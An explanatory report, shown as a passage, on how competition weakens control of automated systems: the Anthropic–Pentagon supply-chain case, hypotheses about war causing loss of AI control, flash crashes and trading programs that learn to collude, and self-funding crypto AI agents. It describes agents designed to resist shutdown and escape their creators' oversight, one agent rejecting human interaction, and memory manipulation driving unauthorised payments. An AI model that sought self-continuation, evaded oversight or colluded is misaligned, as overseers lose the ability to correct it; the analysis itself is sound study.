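The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It objected to a company having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is again an argument about reaction time, but here the person slowing the decision would be an executive at a supplier.

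On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26 and complained that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either use (Fortune, 2026).

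The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

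Because of the two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that a judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March while the case there continued. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. That court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI during a war, according to its reasoning as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

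On August 27 the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue, passed after the Senate raised concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems, covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert those systems. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. It dropped this argument because Anthropic had no such access, and warned of a malicious update instead. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by seeking to make an example of a critic, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

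The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this case depended on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that a supplier's motive did not matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges gave weight to occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks that government users wanted. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had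 worked to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate deception, which would not include an open restriction in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

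The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The definitions do not explain the disagreement about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech, while the majority found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin discussed the officials' conduct in more detail, including the email, sent the day after the designation, that described a deal as close. But Anthropic did refuse the term, and its refusal was plainly the immediate cause of the break.

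On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, and Lin's ruling blocks the wider government ban.

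The case shows how competition among suppliers can weaken a limit on autonomy, though it does not show that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and a refusal protects nobody if one of them takes the contract.

### How war might lead to loss of control

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues looked at all other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state, such as the one in Ukraine. They proposed three hypotheses about how such wars could lead to loss of control over advanced AI.

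- **Deployment.** War makes delay expensive, so armies may put AI into command, logistics or intelligence before anyone has made sure that its goals match theirs. This depends on safety having a real cost in speed or capability. If a safe system performs just as well, there is no reason to skip the work.
- **Powers and access.** A long war uses up officials and officers, and a weakened state may let AI fill their places. A system with hidden aims would then have secret information and the authority to issue orders, with fewer people watching. The effect could be smaller, or even reversed, if the AI helps the remaining staff to supervise more.
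- **Detection and repair.** Leaders who expect a decisive advantage may build AI so deeply into their forces that removing it becomes very costly. Systems from several armies may also interact in ways that no one foresaw. Outsiders might not see a failure inside a war zone, might not be able to trace it to an AI, and might have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues do not put a probability on any of this. They call loss of control the most speculative of the dangers they studied, and say there is little direct evidence about how war affects it. All three hypotheses require weaker states or armed groups to obtain very capable AI, and the small recognition models now in Ukraine are not capable enough. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether these wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers already creates.

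The deployment hypothesis seems the best supported of the three, because armies have hurried drones into use in Ukraine. But those drones are very different from an AI with hidden aims in a command post, and no case in the paper connects the two.

### Do commanders want weapons they cannot predict?

Armies depend on obedience, and an officer has little use for a weapon that might attack the wrong side. People who argue this way want more control over their machines. Kempkey and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument, saying that war could make leaders more cautious about new systems because a failure might be a military or political disaster. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic relied on a similar concern. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's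 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the supply-risk designation by arguing that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Armed forces also have long experience of false alarms. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of more than 20,000 first-stage missile alert conferences at the North American air-defence command between 1977 and 1985. Officers escalated 1,152 of them, fewer than 6%, to a second stage, and none led to a nuclear launch. A system that responded automatically would have had to judge every alert correctly.

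Some analysts also reject the phrase "arms race". Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that military AI did not fit the term's usual meaning of an abnormally rapid build-up driven by rivalry. Spending on it was then a small share of defence budgets, and AI is a general technology with many civilian uses. Scharre still feared that competition would lead countries to cut corners on safety. His point about spending now applies less well to Ukraine, where both sides have built up their drone forces very quickly in response to each other.

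Armed forces do prefer weapons they can control, but they have other needs too. To a commander who already loses most of his drones to jamming, guidance that sometimes picks the wrong vehicle may look like an improvement, especially if the mistakes happen in enemy territory. The objection is therefore weakest for cheap drones that an army short of soldiers sends across a front line, and strongest for nuclear forces and for air defences near friendly aircraft. Yet even the Patriot commanders in Iraq introduced a second look only after a battery shot down the Tornado.

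## What has competition for speed done in financial markets?

Exchanges record every order, and regulators can demand the records when something goes wrong. This makes financial markets one of the best places to check whether fast automated systems surprise their makers, and how much damage they do. People still handled most trades in the 1990s, but programs now handle most of them in nearly every major market, and on the whole this has made trading cheaper.

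### Why a few microseconds are worth money

Suppose a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. The share is worth about £10.005, so the firm earns half a penny a share, or £5, whenever somebody accepts one of its offers. Then share-index futures jump in Chicago, and everyone watching can work out that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer at £10.01, while its rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival gains 4p a share, or £40, at the market maker's expense.

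Nobody in this example has secret information. If the market maker and four rivals are equally fast, one of the rivals wins four times out of five, which costs the market maker £32 on average. It needs more than six ordinary trades to earn that back, so it charges investors more by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Any of the five that falls behind never wins a race, so they all have a reason to buy faster equipment. Once they all have it, their chances are the same as before.

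In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that the design of exchanges causes wasteful competition for speed. They studied S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, and a New York fund that tracks the same index of American shares. A typical price gap between the two lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. Exploiting the gaps between this one pair was worth about $75 million a year. Firms spent heavily to trade on such gaps before their competitors. One new transatlantic cable cost $300 million and was expected to save 5 milliseconds.

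The total cost was hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out orders that fail. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages, including those for failed orders, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. An average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

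The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from one exchange in 2015, that races in the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year. The races cost an investor roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade, and they calculated that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. If the worldwide figure is roughly right, the races are wasteful, but they cost investors little and don't endanger them.

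### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American shares and futures, reconstructed the events in a report whose summary appears in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The sudden fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 worth about $50,000 at the time.

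1. By 2:30 p.m., on a day of worry about European debt, the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. It used a program that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".
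3. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to get back to their usual small holdings. Their rapid trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell 3%.
4. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 but ended up holding only about 200 more. The waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
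5. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise.

The fund's program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. At 9% of volume, 27,000 trades would trigger about 2,430 more sales, even though those trades had absorbed only 200 contracts from sellers. For its previous sale of this size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the fund sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

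The crash then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs were built to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could look for errors. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were matched with placeholder bids of a penny, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

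*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used confidential records that linked every E-Mini trade to an account. It compared how 16 high-frequency accounts traded on May 6 and on the three days before. The statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as before it. Together they held at most about 4,000 contracts at any time over the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The crash was therefore an interaction that nobody designed, in which the fund's program followed its settings, the high-frequency traders kept to their usual limits, and the firms' safety pauses worked.

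Analysts still dispute how much the fund contributed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and made most of its sales after the price had reached its lowest point. The official figures support the second claim, since the fund had sold only 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Research by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, counts against the first, because it found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. American prosecutors later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. Misuse may therefore have added to the pressure, but neither Sarao nor the fund planned a collapse in which shares sold for a penny.

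### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital on August 1, 2012 was one firm's faulty software deployment. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

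In July 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The software reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when the market opened on August 1, orders meant for the new software activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer had its counter, and it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares.

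Knight had received 212 orders of this kind. In the 45 minutes that the program ran, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring software could not show where it came from and fell behind as trading grew. Technicians searched for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg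 there too.

A second technician could have prevented the failure by checking the installation. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that system without considering whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

Knight's failure was simpler than the flash crash, but it is a better example of people failing to stop a machine. Knight's staff were present, knew something was wrong and could have disconnected the system. But they could not diagnose the problem quickly, and they had no rule for when to disconnect the system without a diagnosis.

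### Crashes too fast to see

Most price collapses are much shorter than either of these episodes. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 rapid moves in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, or about 12 per trading day. Each move exceeded 0.8%, took less than 1.5 seconds and included at least ten price changes in the same direction. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, so no trader could have responded to the shortest of these moves.

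The longer events followed a power law, a common market pattern in which large moves are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The power law no longer fit when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than about 950. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below these durations.

In their model, such a phase might be unstable because many traders share few strategies. Each trader looks at the last *m* price movements, up or down, and 2^(*m*+1) different strategies are available. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3, 100 traders share 16 strategies, about six to each. Traders with the same strategy buy or sell together, which moves the price sharply. With *m* = 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical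 price swing in the crowded market, but multiplies it by no more than about 1.4 in the uncrowded one, because independent decisions partly cancel out.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offered a more ordinary explanation. They examined 5,140 of these events from four very volatile months and traced 68% to a single type of order. American shares trade on many exchanges, and the rules protect only the best price at each one. A trader in a hurry can send an order that takes the best price on every exchange, then keeps trading at worse and worse prices on one exchange while better prices are still available on others. In October 2008, 58 trades, all but one of this type, lowered Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds.

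This considerably weakens the interpretation that only machines were involved. If one large order can cause a crash, the speed of the crash does not show that programs were reacting to one another, and a person may have decided to send the order. Johnson and colleagues had argued that no special rule about falling prices could be responsible, because spikes were as common as crashes. That argument does not rule out these orders, which can push prices in either direction. However, the orders do not by themselves explain why the pattern of sizes changed near human reaction times, and Golub and colleagues could not classify 28% of the events.

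*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared such events in different years and also found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, played the dominant role in all of them. Too few orders were waiting near the current price, whatever sent the first order. The harm seems limited because prices often rebounded at once, although Golub and colleagues found that trading conditions worsened after these events, with wider gaps between buying and selling prices.

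### Programs that learn to collude

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can learn a strategy by trial and error and may learn to avoid competing with one another.

Two traders who both discover that a share is underpriced can make more money if each buys less of it. Suppose a block of shares is worth £12 more than its price, and every block either trader buys raises the price of all the blocks by £1. If each buys four blocks, the price rises by £8, so each trader gains £4 per block, or £16 in total. If each buys three, they make £18 apiece. But a trader who buys 4.5 blocks while the other buys three makes £20.25. Because each can gain by buying more while the other holds back, people who form a cartel normally need promises and threats to hold it together.

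Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether learning programs need them too. In their 2025 working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they simulated a market in which a few informed traders knew what an asset was worth. Other traders bought and sold at random, and a market maker set the price after seeing total demand. Each informed trader was a program that kept a score for every action in each situation. It usually chose the action with the best score and occasionally tried another. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

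Over many rounds, the programs learned to trade less than competitors would and so made higher profits. When there was little random trading, an unusual price was a sign that somebody had traded aggressively. The programs learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable to break from cautious trading. When there was a lot of random trading, prices could not be used to detect aggressive trades, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its score for that trade and hardly ever tried it again. Dou and colleagues call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less of the traders' information, so other investors could learn less from them.

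The experiment shows that collusion does not require communication or intent, which is a problem for competition laws that depend on proving an agreement. But it does not show that real trading programs collude. The simulated traders all used the same simple learning method in a stable market, and they had far more time to reach stable behavior than a real firm would allow before changing its program. New traders could not enter the market to take the profits that the colluders passed up.

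There is some evidence from German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, economists found that profit margins rose only once both appeared to be using pricing software. The economists had to infer which stations used it from how often prices changed. It is still unknown whether share-trading programs have a similar effect, partly because outsiders cannot see how the programs learn.

### Halts, limits and kill functions

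A trading halt gives buyers time to return. During the five-second pause on May 6, 2010, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange carried out none until trading restarted with an auction. The pause was too short for people to deliberate, but long enough to stop the fund's program and the fast traders from reacting to each other. It also depended on an operator that could stop every trader at once, and nobody has that power over two opposing armies.

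A halt on one exchange may move the selling to others. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, the New York Stock Exchange paused automatic trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture less than a minute after the futures had hit their low. Both shares kept falling because orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. The SEC then introduced halts for individual shares that applied on every exchange. Since 2013 the American exchanges have also blocked trades outside a band around each share's recent average price.

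Trading halts have become routine, though they can't restore a price that has fallen for a good reason. In December 2018, CME paused trading in share-index futures for 10 seconds several times as prices fell, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). During the pauses, it still accepted orders at a stated price but rejected orders for immediate trades. CME said the pauses prevented a worse fall, though nobody can know what would have happened without them.

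Halts would also have done little to stop Knight's trading. The SEC counted 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading, so a halt triggered by a 10% move would probably have missed most of the 154 stocks involved.

Pre-trade limits are better suited to a failure like Knight's. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block mistaken orders, and orders that would take them past a set financial limit, before they reach an exchange. Knight's runaway trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, without anyone having to find the missed server.

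Limits that apply to each firm separately cannot prevent a collapse that comes from many firms acting within their limits. In the flash crash, the fund could afford its sale and the fast traders kept their holdings small. A limit on how fast one client may sell would have helped, but a broker cannot know how other firms' programs will respond.

A kill function cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. The European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one since 2018. Using one in the first few minutes would have saved Knight a great deal of money. But a kill function cannot undo completed trades, and people who hope to repair a fault may be slow to use it. It can also harm others while protecting the firm that uses it, because withdrawing orders can make a shortage of buyers worse. The penny trades of 2010 happened partly because so many firms withdrew at the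 same time.

### Taking the prize out of speed

To remove the reason for racing, Budish and colleagues propose that an exchange collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the matching trades at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at £10.01. If it did not, its four rivals' orders would land in the same batch and compete on price, which would push the price towards £10.05. Most of the £40 would then go to the market maker. A lead of 5 microseconds would matter only when the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, or about one time in 20,000.

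In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that batching would also make very brief crashes less likely, because market makers would offer to trade more shares if they no longer feared that faster traders would exploit their outdated prices. The prediction is plausible because liquidity was important in those crashes. But batching would not supply buyers for a sale far larger than anyone wanted to absorb. It also would not let people make individual trading decisions again, since a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react.

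Handling trades in rounds at a single price, instead of continuously, would also do little to stop collusion. The simulated market of Dou and colleagues worked this way, and the trading programs colluded anyway. Exchanges have a commercial reason to prefer continuous trading, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own.

### Warnings about AI traders

In February 2025 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a scenario in which AI agents told to maximise profit settle on the same strategies, including coordinated manipulation, and so feed bubbles and crashes. That April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, or might collude without their managers' knowledge. Neither Barr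 nor the committee reported an actual case.

If trading programs did collude in real markets, existing safeguards might not catch it. Pre-trade limits block orders that are too large, but the colluding programs in the simulation placed smaller orders than competing programs would. Sudden price moves trigger trading halts, but collusion need not cause such a move. To detect collusion, a supervisor would have to compare the behaviour of several firms over weeks or months.

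In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It asked them to run AI-specific stress tests. Testing several firms' trading agents together in a simulated market could reveal dangerous interactions that no firm can find by testing its own agent alone.

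## Why do speculators fund AI agents that no one is meant to control?

In 2013 Omohundro predicted "a new kind of autonomous capitalism". A proposal already existed for agents that would run web businesses by themselves, such as renting out storage space or server time. They would trade in bitcoin and use Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to hire people for jobs that needed a human. Because owners could copy profitable agents cheaply, Omohundro expected "automated business arms races" to follow.

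People normally want to keep control of a business they have paid for, but some fund AI agents designed to run without them. One reason is that an agent working around the clock runs up large computing bills, and *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes the appeal of an agent that pays its own. Buyers of tokens tied to an agent have a different reason, because the story of a machine that nobody controls helps attract the next buyer.

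### Wallets, rented servers and sealed hardware

A bank account belongs to a named person or company, but anyone who knows a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money in it. A program can store that number too. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that software could therefore do business on its own behalf, with no person or company behind its finances. Some advocates consider this essential. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents without their own money remain dependent on human sponsors.

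The agent also needs a computer to run on. SporeStack, an online marketplace, sells and renews servers entirely through Bitcoin payments and a software interface, so a program can be the customer. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents a design for a network of file-sharing servers that pay for their own hosting in this way. Networks such as Phala also sell computing power from many separate owners for cryptocurrency.

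Sealed hardware can then block the creator's access to the agent. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that hides a program's code and memory from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. If an agent generates its private key inside one, nobody else sees the key. This protects token buyers from a creator who might empty the wallet and disappear. It also prevents anyone from inspecting the agent's memory or taking its money when it misbehaves.

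The hardware prevents the machine's operator from reading the agent's memory, but it does not keep the agent running. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the operator can interrupt a sealed program and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases everything the program has stored since then.

### Truth Terminal

The first famous agent of this kind, Truth Terminal, began as performance art. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created the chatbot, which posted provocative and absurd messages on the social network X. It also posted requests for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. GOAT, a memecoin linked to the bot, reached a peak value of $1 billion in December 2024. People buy memecoins, which are tokens based on jokes or trends, mainly in the hope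 that others will pay more for them.

Speculators put a price on the attention Truth Terminal attracted, so it did not have to provide a service worth $1 billion to anyone. Developers then released ElizaOS, a free toolkit for building agents with wallets and social media accounts, and thousands of agents soon used it.

### Spore.fun

In December 2024 Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun, which they described as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". It made speculation the condition of an agent's survival. Hu and Rong studied it for four months, using the agents' posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of the developers. The rules gave each agent the following life cycle:

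1. The agent launches its own memecoin on Pump.fun, a website for creating tokens, and opens an account on X to promote it.
2. It uses money from the token to rent sealed computers from Phala, where its language model runs.
3. If the token's fully diluted valuation reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. This valuation is the token's price multiplied by the total number of tokens. Its offspring get slightly different settings, such as how often to post.
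4. If the token does not reach the threshold in time (14 days, for example), the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

Tokens can reach the $500,000 valuation threshold without buyers having paid that much. If there are a billion tokens, the price has to reach only a twentieth of a cent, and a few eager buyers may be enough to set it. People were supposed to influence the agents only from outside, by trading and posting. Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) add in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* that holders of a parent agent's token voted on the character and purpose of its children.

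The original agent had two children, named Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent was still running. Its token was worth $1.1 million in total, and its wallet held about $114,000.

Much of the damage came from traders known as snipers. Pump.fun raises the price of a new token as people buy it, so the earliest buyers pay least. Anyone can watch the wallets on a blockchain, and the snipers watched the ones that paid for new launches. When a parent launched a child's token, the snipers bought the initial supply in the same block, a batch of transactions recorded together.

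An invented example shows why this paid. Suppose the price rises steadily from 1 cent to 10 cents as buyers take a million tokens. A sniper who buys the first 200,000 pays $3,800. Once other people have bought the rest, the sniper can sell those 200,000 tokens back down the same price curve for $18,200. The other buyers lose the difference, and the new agent's token collapses.

Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out the first generation, presumably meaning the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven launches and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. That hurt honest buyers of the other six, who complained of a planned swindle. In the next version, the agent started several launches, abandoned any with suspicious early purchases, and published a token's address only once its buyers looked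 genuine. All of this happened within three months.

The developers also had not foreseen how speculators and trolls would behave. Speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as the tokens existed, so the agents' prospects depended more on public excitement than on the settings they had inherited. Trolls discovered that the agents stored every reply they received, and that they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it many times.

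Adam and Eve also diverged, although they had identical code. After they had spent about two weeks in different conversations on X, a developer suggested adding community-chosen features to their offspring. Adam posted that its line should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then gave the two lines different rules. Adam's descendants would get no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept human proposals and set money aside for running costs. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories and chance rather than intention. With only one pair of agents, nobody can tell how much of the split came from memory and how much from chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

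The altered memory is the most worrying of these surprises for agents that hold money. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which small changes to the memory of ElizaOS agents led them to make unauthorised payments. A stranger who knows what to post may therefore be able to control an agent even if its creator cannot.

Spore.fun was less independent than its rules suggested. The developers wrote the defences against snipers, which Hu and Rong consider crucial to the later generations' survival. They also had a kill switch that could shut down any agent. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number from accounts that used its software interface. It could also suspend accounts it considered manipulative, which could harm an agent that relied on attention for income nearly as much as losing its server.

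### Automaton and the price of staying switched on

Token sales funded the agents in Spore.fun. In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil announced an agent that was supposed to fund itself by working. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's description, states the central rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Anyone can download the program and give an automaton its first instruction. The automaton creates a wallet, rents a server from a service called Conway Cloud, and pays for each use of a language model.

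An automaton's behaviour depends on how much money it has. It uses the best available models when it has plenty, and switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks when funds run low. Close to zero, it uses its model as little as possible and looks for "any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. A successful automaton can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a child with its own instructions. It can also rewrite most of its own code, although its creator may inspect every change.

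Conway Research tried to prevent this pressure from producing criminals. It gave each automaton three laws that the automaton cannot edit and that all its children inherit. The laws forbid it to harm or deceive anyone and require it to accept death rather than break the first. But protecting the file that contains the laws does not guarantee that the model will follow them. An automaton also uses its weakest model when it is closest to running out of money, so its judgement is probably worst when it has the strongest incentive to cheat.

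Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected within days. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him as saying that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI is bad for the world. He wrote that for now this produces "slop" instead of solving people's problems, and that with more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity. Christopher thought developers should run more experiments like this, but in controlled settings. He noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. Conway Research's description gives no figures for what any automaton has earned.

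### When would an agent no longer need a sponsor?

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent would need to operate without its creator. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that pays for its own operation and can keep running without continuing human involvement, and it describes four levels of progress towards that state.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
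|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use software tools while a sponsor pays | End the program or cancel its access |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its server or account |
| 3 | Set up copies of itself on other servers | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Change its methods and code when platforms block it | Action by several companies or authorities |

Qu and colleagues accept that no agent has reached the fourth level, but they consider it a near-term possibility. An agent enters the second level when its expected revenue, E[*R*], at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

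E[*R*] ≥ *C*

Here *C* includes the language model, other software tools, servers, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts.

The best public accounts for testing this condition come from OpenLife, a project that ran six agents on the open internet from spring 2026. The agents had money, memory and internet access, and no task except to keep themselves going (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLife*). One agent, sami, published its finances in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife). It had a budget of $30 a day and earned about 63 cents a day, so it would have needed 47 times the income to break even.

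The cost figure is exactly 79 times $30, so it is probably an allowance rather than a record of spending. Masumori and colleagues instead report that the agents started with $600, then received $15 a day from May 9 because none could earn enough to continue. The two accounts also differ on income. Sami counted $50 earned in its second week for building a bot for a client, while the researchers count a $5 book sale on day 85 as the first money an agent earned outside any task they had assigned. These differences hardly affect the result, since $50 would have covered only 4% of the cost even at $15 a day for all 79 days.

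Sami also lists in its post where it looked for income. One publishing site banned its account, another suspended it, and a third limited how often it could post. One marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and another never produced any work. The obstacle was getting access to customers, rather than clients rejecting finished jobs. Sites often ask for a phone number or proof that the user is human.

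### What better models change

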